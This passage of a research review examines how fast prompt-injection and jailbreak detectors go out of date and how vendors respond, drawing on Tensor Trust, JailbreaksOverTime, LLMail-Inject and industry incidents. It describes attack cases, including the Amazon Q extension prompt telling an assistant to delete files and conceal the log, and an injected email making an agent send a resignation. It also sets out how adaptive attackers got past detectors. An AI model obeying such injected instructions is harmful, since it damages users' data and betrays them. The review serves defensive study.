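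For a guardrail vendor, this pattern favours a quick signature over a more thorough update. Retraining takes Cisco days to weeks, and most of the copying seen in Tensor Trust would be over by then. A signature could stop exact copies in the meantime, but it might miss altered ones. In another 14.8 per cent of successful hijacks, the attacker had earlier received a similar but not identical text.

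### What the victims changed

Many players also repaired their defences. Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 breaches, counting only the first time each group of similar attack texts defeated a given player. The player was active in the game during the following week in only 27 per cent of cases, and the table covers those cases.

| Time since the breach | Put a changed defence in place | Tested the attack on their own defence | Used the attack on someone else |
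|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32% | 20% | 15% |
| 1 day | 62% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 week | 78% | 42% | 45% |

To find out whether the changes helped, Chen and colleagues compared how often similar attacks succeeded before and after each change. They then subtracted the shift in the same attacks' success rate against other players over the same period. Otherwise, an attack that was becoming less effective everywhere would make the change look better than it was.

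The attack success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more on the repaired accounts than for other defenders (95 per cent confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2 points). In the raw figures, which cover a slightly larger set of breaches, attacks on the repaired accounts succeeded 54 per cent of the time before the change and 24 per cent after it, while the rate for other defenders went from 30 to 28 per cent.

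The estimate of 24.5 points uses only 203 of the 12,531 breaches, because the comparison needs attacks on both the victim and other players, both before and after a repair. These breaches involved unusually popular attacks and very active players. Attackers also chose whether to return, so the attacks after a repair may differ from those before it. I think the repairs probably helped, since the result holds when any one of the most influential groups of attacks is left out, but about a quarter of the later attacks still succeeded.

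### What to tell the victim of an attack

Chen and colleagues suggest that a security product could describe an attack's technique and the instruction it overcame without showing the full text, or withhold the text until the owner has changed the defence. The product could also let owners test a revised defence against the attack without exporting it. Because very active players did most of the copying, a vendor could watch for accounts that make many attempts and have started to use a recently successful text. Chen and colleagues present these as hypotheses for others to test.

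How much detail a customer needs about an attack depends on who makes the repair. If the vendor can update the guardrail itself, the customer may need to know only that an attack occurred and what it reached. The exact text of the attack is more useful to a developer who has to rewrite an application's instructions. A summary could slow that developer down, and an attacker could still learn the technique from it.

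Waiting for everyone to make repairs before publishing an attack's text could take a very long time. Of all breached accounts in Tensor Trust, including those whose owners never returned, only 17 per cent had a changed defence after a day and 21 per cent after a week. A short delay makes more sense for a vendor that can protect all its customers from one place. The proposed SAFE exchange would also have to decide whether to delay publishing each test based on a real incident.

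The percentages should not be applied to security products. Every Tensor Trust player could gain by attacking others, whereas a bank's security team that finds an attack in its logs is unlikely to try it on another bank. Public forums and published reports are more like the game because their readers may include active attackers. Feuds between players also contributed to the copying in the game. When Chen and colleagues left out pairs who had attacked each other at least five times, the estimated effect of receiving a successful attack fell from 8.8 to 5.4 points.

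The players were also volunteers competing for virtual money against models from 2023. The records don't show whether a player opened an entry in the attack history. Real attackers seldom see so clearly what worked for someone else. I still expect them to copy successful attacks quickly when they can see them, but nobody has shown how often they can see them.

### Why new techniques have no single rate

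Chen and colleagues found 271,378 distinct attack texts in the Tensor Trust records, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. That is about 1,100 per day, but many are small edits of each other rather than new attacks, so the researchers grouped similar texts into families.

They measured similarity by breaking each text into overlapping sequences of five characters. The word "access", for example, contains "acces" and "ccess". The similarity of texts A and B is

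J = (sequences found in both A and B) / (sequences found in A or B or both)

If two texts each have 100 different sequences and share 75 of them, they have 125 between them, and J is 75 / 125 = 0.6. A text joined an existing family if its estimated similarity to that family's earliest member was at least 0.6. Otherwise it started a new family. The number of families depends on this threshold.

| Similarity needed to join a family | Families | New families per day |
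|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98,695 | about 400 |
| 0.6 | 121,226 | about 500 |
| 0.8 | 163,976 | about 670 |

None of these is a count of techniques. The research assistant compared 30 pairs of texts that were in different families at a threshold of 0.6 but in the same family at 0.5, and judged that both texts used the same technique in 73 per cent of the pairs. The pairs were chosen because they were close to the threshold, so the figure does not apply to families in general, but it does show that many separate families share a technique. Two attacks can also use the same role-play in completely different words, and no threshold of this kind would group them.

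At the other extreme, Pfister and colleagues needed only nine categories for the attacks in Gandalf. Counting every new text as a new attack gives hundreds a day, whereas new categories hardly ever appear. The definition of a repeat attack also affects how well repairs seem to work. Chen and colleagues found a relative fall in success of 47.4 points when they counted only exact repeats of the attack, but 16.5 points when they used the loosest families. The two estimates are based on somewhat different breaches, but it makes sense that a repair would work best against the text that prompted it.

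Experts also disagree about whether individual attacks are new. Aim Labs said it had found EchoLeak with a new technique, which it named "LLM Scope Violation", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Willison considered it an extension of known attacks. Whether EchoLeak adds to a count of new techniques therefore depends on which view is used.

Counting CVE entries would avoid arguments over whether two attacks are different, but it would miss many attacks. The Hacker News reports that Google strengthened its Gemini assistant after researchers at the security company SafeBreach attacked it through calendar invitations. One of them, Or Yair, then got around the new defences, and Google fixed that bypass too. SafeBreach lists no CVE entry for Yair's finding. A vendor that announces how many new zero-days it has found should therefore explain how it decides that two attacks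 are different, and which detector missed them.

### From a report to a fix

A fix can take months when the type of flaw is unfamiliar, as it was with EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) attributes the following dates to Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, the company behind Aim Labs. Aim's researchers had studied how Copilot works for about three months when they found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. It completed the fix that month, and Aim published its findings on 11 June.

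Gruss said the fix took five months, which he considered very slow for this kind of flaw. He thought this was partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Because Aim waited to publish its report, attackers could not use it to learn of the flaw before it was fixed. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. If so, customers were protected before any real attack.

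In a real attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, someone added a prompt to its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The dates before the release come from the attacker's account to the news site 404 Media, quoted in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. The date of the replacement comes from CyberInsider.

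- Late June 2025: the attacker proposes a change to the extension's public code from an account with no special access.
- 13 July: the attacker inserts the malicious code.
- 17 July: Amazon releases it to users as part of version 1.84.0.
- 19 July: Amazon replaces that version with 1.85.0.
- 23 July: Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes a security bulletin.
- 25 July: AWS revises the bulletin.

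The bad version was therefore current for about two days. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported a weakness in its system for building software. While investigating, AWS found that someone had already used this weakness to steal a key that allowed changes to the code. The bulletin does not give the date AWS received the report, so the time from report to fix cannot be calculated from it. The attacker got in through a conventional flaw, and only the instruction they inserted was a prompt attack.

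The bulletins also show why it is worth checking for later versions. AWS first wrote that the problem had not affected any end users. Two days later, in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), it acknowledged that users had received the malicious code but said a syntax error had prevented it from running. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* quotes the AWS specialist Corey Quinn, who doubted that the company could know this. The prompt told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the victim's computer, where Amazon would not see them.

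The best-dated case from 2026 is CoSnitch, a set of three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Personal. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot Personal Flaws Could Let One Click Exfiltrate Data* (2026) reports that one click on a prepared link could have sent an attacker data from the victim's connected apps. The attack relied partly on an undocumented feature of Copilot's web links, which had come up in Copilot's output during testing. Varonis Threat Labs, which discovered the flaws, says it told Microsoft in December 2025 and that the patches came out on 18 August 2026. The three flaws share one CVE entry, CVE-2026-24301.

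Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, even though it had dealt with EchoLeak the year before, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain slow fixes. Microsoft may have considered CoSnitch less urgent because the victim had to click a link, whereas EchoLeak needed no action from the victim.

Two cases are too few for an average, and a larger collection of public cases would be biased. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that many of the flaws Johann Rehberger reported to AI companies were still unfixed when he published them after 90 or 120 days. Unfixed flaws have no repair time, so an average of completed fixes would leave out the slowest cases. Other fixes get little or no publicity. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies rewarded researchers for finding flaws in their agents and then kept quiet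 about the flaws.

Publication sometimes speeds up a fix. Notion, which makes note and document software, received a report of a problem in its AI assistant on 24 December 2025 and closed it as "Not Applicable" five days later. It fixed the problem only after the details became public on 7 January, according to Breached.Company's *The Lethal Trifecta Strikes*. This is a secondary account of one case, but it is a reason not to promise vendors unlimited secrecy.

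Conventional flaws can be easier to fix because developers recognise them. According to TechRadar's *Critical AWS supply chain vulnerability*, AWS fixed another weakness in its build system soon after the security company Wiz reported it in late August 2025. One case does not show that conventional flaws are generally fixed faster, and neither do VulnCheck's percentages, which concern when attacks begin.

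### Until every customer has protection

The time to protection is the sum of three delays:

time to protection = time until someone notices the attack + time to produce a fix + time for the fix to reach every customer

The time from report to fix covers roughly the middle delay, so a company could fix every reported flaw within a day and still leave customers exposed for months if nobody noticed the attacks.

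Measuring how long a new attack goes unnoticed requires records from before its discovery, like those used in the 2012 antivirus search. No guardrail vendor seems to have published such a measurement.

A fix reaches users quickly when the software runs on the vendor's own servers, as with EchoLeak. With the Amazon Q extension, AWS could only stop new downloads of the bad version, 1.84.0, and existing copies stayed on users' computers until they updated. The extension had more than 950,000 installations in total, but AWS did not say how many copies of 1.84.0 remained or for how long. Guardrail updates also take longer to reach customers who install the guardrails on their own machines, or when the vendor releases an update gradually, as Cisco does.

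It is also unclear when a customer counts as protected. Google's first improvement to Gemini did not stop Yair, and repaired accounts in Tensor Trust still lost to about a quarter of similar attacks. It would be useful to report the share of variants that an update blocks, along with its false positive rate. For each new technique, a vendor could then publish the date of the earliest matching prompt in its records, the date its staff recognised the attack, and the dates the update reached half and all of its customers.

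| Interval | Best available value | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to first attempt | Minutes, in Gandalf | Weak: one statement by Lakera's chief executive in The Stack, with no supporting data |
| First success to copying | Victims reused 10.0% of successful attacks within a week; 81% of two-week reuse came within a day | Strong for Tensor Trust, from Chen and colleagues; uncertain for real attackers |
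| Report to fix | About 5 months for EchoLeak and 8 months for CoSnitch | Moderate for each case, with dates mostly from the discoverers; no reliable average |
| First use to protection for all customers | No published measurement found | The Amazon Q case shows only that the bad version was current for about 2 days |
| For comparison: exploited software flaws attacked on or before CVE publication | 23.6% in 2024, 28.96% in 2025, 23.43% in the first half of 2026 | Large catalogue, from Garrity; the CVE date is only a rough guide to when a flaw became known |

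## How fast detectors go out of date, and whether retraining keeps up

An update protects customers only while new attacks resemble the ones the detector learned from. Attacks and harmless prompts both change over time. Researchers call this drift, and it makes existing detectors less accurate. A vendor can retrain, but Cisco, for example, needs days to weeks to release a new version, so it matters how quickly the old one gets worse.

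Most public collections of attacks can't be used to measure how fast detectors go out of date, or whether retraining keeps up, because they have no dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift however a researcher divides it. Even with dates, a test is misleading if the training data includes attacks from after the test period, because a real detector can't be trained on future attacks.

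### Ten months of jailbreaks, mostly simulated

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries come from real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing websites, and 54 more were found among the chatbot conversations.

The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 reusable jailbreaks and their changing vote totals from 188 copies of the site saved by the Internet Archive. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day by simulating two kinds of user. A novice picks jailbreaks with probability proportional to their total votes (upvotes minus downvotes), while an experienced user favors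 them in proportion to how fast their votes are rising. Each draw is equally likely to come from either user.

Suppose three jailbreaks have 60, 30 and 10 votes and are gaining 0, 2 and 8 votes a day. A novice picks the third and newest 10 per cent of the time, and an experienced user picks it 80 per cent of the time. If each group makes about half the attacks, that jailbreak accounts for about 45 per cent of the day's total. A new jailbreak can therefore spread quickly and later give way to another. Piet and colleagues attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak so that a detector couldn't memorise the requests.

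Votes don't directly measure how often people use a jailbreak, and privacy restrictions kept the researchers from testing on model providers' real traffic. They also treated each jailbreak as first appearing on the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the early period when only a few people have the attack and defenders would most like to find it. The 3,000 attacks came from only 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appears about 40 times on average. The collection is therefore much better for studying how familiar attacks rise and fall than how new ones begin.

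### What the first month's detector missed later

Piet and colleagues trained a detector, based on a small Llama model, on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the next nine. With the false positive rate held at 0.1 per cent, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

The table gives misses at two false positive rates, and figures from one column should not be compared with figures from the other.

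| Detector | Period tested | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate | Missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | All later months | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Trained once | Last month | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | All later months | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | Last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | All later months | 0.3% | 0.2% |

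The detector clearly got worse, but the exact figures are uncertain. If the data is spread evenly, the last month contains about 390 attacks, and 5.5 per cent of those is about 21. One or two popular jailbreaks that the detector missed could account for most of these. The averages for the detector trained once also have a margin of error of 2 percentage points, because its accuracy varied a lot when Piet and colleagues repeated the training.

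Nobody in this data was trying to get past the detector, and Piet and colleagues assume attackers who don't know about it or don't adapt to it. They think the jailbreaks changed because model makers kept training their models to resist the popular ones. They studied only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, that work in a single message, and that anyone can reuse with a different harmful request. Attacks spread over a conversation or written for one purpose may change at a different rate. A detector would presumably go out of date sooner against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence.

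### Retraining a detector on its own labels

People could label every new prompt each week, but that would cost far too much. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method, self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels itself:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and engineers train a detector on them.
2. For the next week, the detector labels each new prompt as a jailbreak or as harmless.
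3. Engineers add the week's prompts to the training data and treat the detector's labels as correct.
4. They train a new version on everything collected so far, and it labels the following week's prompts.

This reduced the miss rate from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent at a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, with no human labels after the first month. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

A detector can learn from its own labels when a new jailbreak resembles earlier ones enough for the current version to flag it. The next version then also learns the jailbreak's new features, and can use them to recognise a later jailbreak that shares little with the first month's. The method depends on jailbreaks changing little between retrainings, and Piet and colleagues credit its success to the slow drift in their data.

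Self-training also needs a good initial detector. When the first version was trained on one week of data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so the next table uses 0.3 and 1 per cent.

| Retraining after a one-week start | Missed at a 0.3% false positive rate | Missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 2.0% |
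| Weekly, own labels | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Monthly, own labels | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Every two months, own labels | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the 1 per cent rate, self-training was slightly worse than doing nothing. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but correct labels were much better after a weak start.

Attempts to save money also left retraining with little or no benefit. With a full month of initial data and a 1 per cent false positive rate, the detector missed 0.2 per cent of attacks when it retrained on all the data, but 2.2 per cent when it retrained only on the half it was least sure about, which is no better than never retraining. Two cheaper models also gained little or nothing from retraining on their own labels, though both did very well with correct labels.

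A guardrail vendor might struggle to meet these conditions. Self-training needs a continuous supply of prompts, including harmless ones, but some customers share only verdicts. Weekly retraining is also near the fastest schedule that Cisco's staged release allows. However, in the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly when the first version had a full month's start.

### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

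Self-training can't help with an attack that looks nothing like the earlier ones, because the detector will probably label it harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does, regardless of how it looks. It assumes that a reusable jailbreak will also work with other harmful requests.

The system first uses OpenAI's moderation tool to check whether the model's answer to a prompt was harmful. If it was, a language model replaces the harmful request in the prompt with a gap. The system fills the gap with each of ten known harmful requests, one for each kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model, Mistral-7B. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

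Asking for different kinds of harm keeps a prompt from scoring high just because it tells a harmful story. If a long prompt is a single harmful story, the small model may ignore each inserted request and continue the story. All ten answers could then be harmful, but they would all contain the same kind of harm, so the prompt would score one out of ten.

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, active monitoring missed 4.1 per cent of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. It missed 18.5 per cent of all jailbreak attempts, mostly because it ignores attempts that fail. The self-trained detector missed 0.2 per cent of all attempts at the same false positive rate.

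The two systems ranked in the opposite order on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested both on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that do not appear in their collection, in which a program searches for text that makes a model comply. The table counts only attacks that produced a harmful answer.

| Unfamiliar attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
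| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

A detector that had caught almost everything for nine months then missed about nine in ten attacks of a new kind. This is probably the most useful result in the study for anyone interested in zero-days, because no one could have predicted the failure from the detector's excellent record.

Active monitoring acts only after the model has answered, so at least one attack has to succeed first. It also needs access to private conversations. It would miss most prompt injections, since an email that an assistant sends to the wrong person may contain no harmful text. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to show possible new attacks to analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data.

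### Learning a technique from one example

Once an analyst has found a new attack, the vendor would like to block the whole technique without waiting for more examples. The first careful test of this idea is now about two years old. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, took six jailbreak techniques and gave each defence one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per technique, much as Cisco's plug-ins do. The defences used these examples in five ways:

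- writing text patterns, like automatic signatures
- retraining a guardrail, Llama Guard 2
- training a simple classifier on embeddings
- showing the guardrail the most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt
- adding a protective passage to the user's prompt

Retraining the guardrail worked best. Averaged over three target models, it cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6 per cent for versions of the techniques it had been trained on and by 93.6 per cent for unseen variants. Of every 1,000 attacks that used to succeed, about 4 would still get through if they used familiar versions, and about 64 if they used unseen variants. Text patterns were also very effective against familiar versions but lost much more of their effect on variants, which fits what vendors say about signatures.

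The retrained guardrail let through about 12 per cent of attacks across both tests combined without the generated examples, and about 1.3 per cent with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, but less.

Peng and colleagues call the variants "out-of-distribution", which can mislead, because every defence had already been given an example of every technique it was tested on. In the test of attacks written in cipher, for instance, the unseen variant used a different code. The experiment therefore shows how well a defence generalises within a technique, but not how well it handles a technique it has been given no examples of. The effect on harmless users may also be worse elsewhere, because the guardrail was trained and tested on harmless queries from the same collection.

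Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues think the approach suits cases where each failure does little damage, and they warn against relying on it alone when a single answer could cause serious harm.

They adapted to all six techniques at once, whereas a live guardrail encounters them one at a time and may forget older ones as it learns. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested this by updating one guardrail on ten attack types in sequence, with each update building on the last. The guardrail learned the new types and kept most of its ability to block the old ones, although some types took more updates than others. This makes repeated retraining look more practical, but the guardrail still needed examples of each new type before it could learn it.

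### When attackers return after an update

None of these experiments let people attack the improved defence, but the public competition described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) did. Participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an email its user had not asked for. They knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded, but they could not see the assistant's answers.

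The defences included spotlighting, TaskTracker, Microsoft's Prompt Shields, and a second language model acting as judge. Spotlighting marks the email's text so that the assistant can tell it from the user's request. TaskTracker measures how a model's internal activity changes when it reads an email, to detect whether the email has drawn it away from its task. Some levels combined all of them.

| | First phase | Second phase |
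|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 | 13 March to 17 April 2025 |
| New participants | 621 | 218 |
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Distinct emails | 169,598 | 38,497 |
| Distinct emails that made the assistant use its email tool, detected or not | 25,323 (15%) | 3,688 (10%) |

In the first phase, about 3,000 submissions, or fewer than 1 per cent, completed every step undetected. Detectors caught another 21,400 that would otherwise have worked, or roughly 88 per cent of all fully working attacks. The assistant used its email tool in about 4 per cent of cases where the email escaped detection and 19 per cent of cases where it was caught, which suggests that disguising an attack often weakens it.

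The organisers then strengthened almost all the defences. They installed a newer version of Prompt Shields and newer models for TaskTracker, and added warnings to the assistant's instructions. They also gave a language model the attacks that had fooled the judge and told it to improve the judge's instructions. A new blocklist covered successful attacks from the first phase and paraphrases of them.

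The blocklist compares sentences by their embeddings. For each known attack sentence, a language model writes k paraphrases, and software measures how far each one lies from the original. The largest distance becomes that sentence's threshold, and the blocklist stops any new sentence that falls within it. If the same model writes one more paraphrase in the same way, the chance that it lies beyond the threshold is at most 1 / (k + 1), or 1 per cent for 99 paraphrases. This guarantee covers only that model's paraphrases. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it does not extend to people trying to get past the blocklist, who will write differently.

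In the first phase, about one in six of the teams that tried beat the complete set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini on its hardest-looking level, where the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email. Nobody beat the complete set on that model in the second phase, but this phase lasted only five weeks, left out that level and kept the one where GPT-4o-mini had been most secure. A leaderboard from the second phase shows three teams beating the full set when it protected a weaker model, Phi-3. Abdelnabi and colleagues caution that too much changed at once to tell which improvement helped.

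A full set of defences also raises false alarms. When the researchers tested it on 1,000 real business emails from Enron, 10 per cent triggered at least one detector. The researchers accept that this rate is too high for a deployed product.

After the competition, each detector was run on the emails that had made the assistant use its tool. This comparison is more informative than the success rates because each row shows the same detector's results on both sets of attacks.

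| Detector | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shields, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Updating Prompt Shields raised its detection rate by 6 to 7 percentage points, but the change in attacks lowered it by 18 to 19. The newer version therefore caught a smaller share of the second-phase attacks than the older version had caught of the first. Prompt Shields lost far more detection in a few months, as people who knew the defences adapted their attacks, than the detector in the jailbreak data lost in nine months of drift. The judge lost less than that detector, with its miss rate rising from 0.6 to 3.5 per cent. The two studies used different attacks and false positive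 rates, so these comparisons are only rough.

TaskTracker, by contrast, caught more of the later attacks. It examines how an email affects the model instead of how the email is worded, so rewording may help an attacker less. The attacks that got past the other new defences may also have happened to be easier for TaskTracker to detect. Its newer versions used the same training data as the original, so their better results came from better underlying models, not from the attacks collected in the first phase.

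Research on malware detectors also suggests that keeping up with drift and resisting an adaptive attacker are different problems. *REPLICANT* (2026) compared existing ways of updating detectors over three years of malware and found none that improved both. Combining the standard method for drift with training on deliberately altered malware kept the detector current, but attackers with full knowledge of the detector succeeded about 19 per cent of the time. The paper's new method kept the detector equally current and reduced that figure to 0.6 per cent. Nobody seems to have shown the same for prompt attacks, but retraining every week on ordinary traffic may not make a vendor's detector harder to attack.

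### Automated attackers inside the laboratories

AI developers can build their own automated attackers instead of waiting for outside attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for the company's browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on things for its user. A language model writes an attack and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The model then revises the attack and tries again. Reinforcement learning trains the model by rewarding successful attacks.

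In one example, the automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against a class of attacks the automated attacker had found, and released it to all Atlas users. It says some of the attack strategies had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, but it gives no success rates before or after the update. OpenAI can also copy attacks seen in live use and put them through the same loop. It says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

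OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes how the company trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6.

In scenarios not used to train it, GPT-Red found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a new class of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05 per cent of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

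All these figures are OpenAI's own. The last one is the least informative about new attacks because GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker, which makes the test closer to testing a detector on variants of attacks it has already seen. The test against human testers is better evidence that GPT-Red finds attacks people would miss. It is still unknown how often people find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and crowd-sourced attacks would be a good way to check.

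*DARWIN* (2026) applies a similar loop to a guardrail, which keeps training on the output of an attacker that adds new strategies over time. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe prompts on nine benchmarks, more than any other guardrail in the comparison. But the prompts in these benchmarks don't change in response to the guardrail, so this result has the same weakness as replaying stored attacks.

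### Variants, new techniques and unfamiliar data

The experiments differ most in how much the test attacks had in common with what the defence had already seen.

| Defence | Result on familiar techniques | Result on unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training (Piet and colleagues) | 0.3% missed at a 0.1% false positive rate | 86% to 90% of two automated kinds missed |
| Active monitoring (Piet and colleagues) | 4.1% of working jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | 21% to 49% of the same kinds missed |
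| Guardrail retrained from one example (Peng and colleagues) | Attack success cut by 99.6%, or 93.6% on unseen variants | Not tested |
| Newer Prompt Shields (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | 67.8% of first-phase attacks caught | 48.7% of second-phase attacks caught, a mixture of variants and newer approaches |
| GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red (OpenAI) | 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded | No figure for attacks from an independent attacker |

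Based on the results for variants, a vendor should expect to block most copies and light rewordings of an attack soon after learning of it. Detectors did much worse on new techniques, though there are few results. Only Piet and colleagues tested a regularly retrained detector on whole kinds of attack missing from its training data, and they tried just two kinds.

Several studies from 2026 address this question by changing where the test data comes from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. For its main test, it trains a classifier on all but one of the datasets and tests it on the one left out. This is stricter than the usual method of pooling all the data and testing on a random part of it. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a classifier tested the usual way can score well by recognising a dataset's style. Leaving out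 one dataset isn't always enough, and the researchers had to merge the prompts from Gandalf and a similar game, Mosscap, because both used the same password instructions.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors from Meta and Protect AI on several kinds of unfamiliar data. It cites work finding that the usual testing method overstates a common measure of accuracy by several points, and that several detectors already in commercial use fail on indirect attacks. A dataset left out of training may still contain old techniques in a different style, or be older than the training data, so these tests measure how well a detector works on unfamiliar data but not how fast it goes out of date.

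A detector can also get worse when attackers do nothing new. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text, and separately on prompts in a different format, for example inside the structured data that programs exchange. Changing the format mainly caused more false alarms, because detectors had learned to associate certain layouts with attacks. A customer could suddenly cause the same problem by connecting a chatbot to a new tool. Retraining on harmless examples in the new format might fix it, but adding more examples of attacks would not.

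*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) proposes a separate alarm for attacks from sources unlike any known one, which a detector may be unable to classify reliably. The alarm does not determine whether a particular prompt has succeeded, and it is designed to run alongside an ordinary guardrail. It could save vendors much effort by showing analysts when to look for a new technique, instead of leaving them to retrain on a fixed schedule without knowing whether the detector's labels are still right.

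## Why learning from past attacks leaves gaps

Companies that sell guardrails know that their detectors miss new kinds of attack. Swanda and colleagues, who build Cisco's guardrail, argue that this makes speed the priority.

### The argument for rapid response

Swanda and colleagues start from the claim that nobody knows how to stop every attack on a machine-learning model. Detection models do badly on attacks unlike their training data, and vendors have to run them at very low false positive rates, which lets more attacks through. Attackers also look for a way past each new version as soon as it comes out. Swanda and colleagues conclude that a vendor should put less effort into building the best possible detector at one moment and more into updating it continually, which they call "the only practical solution". The aim is to block an attack before it spreads to a large share of customers.

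The starting claim is well supported. Researchers acting as adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, and Swanda and colleagues believe attackers can get past every current detection system under some conditions.

The word "only" is harder to defend. If some attacks will always get past the detector, vendors can respond faster, but developers can also build their applications so that a successful attack does little damage. Swanda and colleagues mention one such design in their review of earlier work. Their conclusion makes more sense as advice to vendors, who can update a guardrail but usually can't redesign their customers' applications.

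They also expect the system to reinforce itself, because "each threat interaction" should lead to stronger defences. This requires someone to find the attack among a great many harmless prompts, early enough to protect later targets, and label it correctly.

### Finding rare attacks among harmless prompts

Suppose a guardrail checks one million prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks (both numbers are invented). Piet and colleagues found that their weekly retrained detector caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

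The detector would flag almost all of the 100 attacks. It would also flag 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is about 1,000, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts would be for real attacks.

The result depends heavily on how rare attacks are, and vendors publish little about that.

| Attacks per million prompts (invented) | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
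|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 50% |

Catching the last 0.3 per cent of attacks would barely change these shares. With 100 attacks a day, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent for half the alerts to be real. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. The collection that Piet and colleagues used has 19,650 harmless queries, so a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean only about two false positives.

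False alerts also take time from the people who are supposed to spot new techniques. At two minutes per alert, 1,100 alerts would take about 37 hours, or a day's work for five people. Cisco instead reviews a sample, favouring prompts that look risky or new. If a new technique accounted for only one of the day's alerts, a random sample of 200 would include it less than one time in five. Cisco's method should do much better than that, but it relies on the software to recognise what is new.

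### The people attacked first

Now suppose that a new attack gets past the guardrail, and that the vendor's staff need several examples before they can write an update. The average number of attacks that succeed before the update takes effect is roughly

k/q + λL

where:

- k is the number of examples the staff need.
- q is the probability that they notice any one successful attack.
- λ is the number of successful attacks per hour.
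- L is the number of hours it takes to write and release the update.

The first part of the formula counts the attacks that succeed before the staff have enough examples. If they notice one in ten successful attacks, then on average ten attacks succeed for each example they collect. The second part counts the attacks that succeed while they prepare the update.

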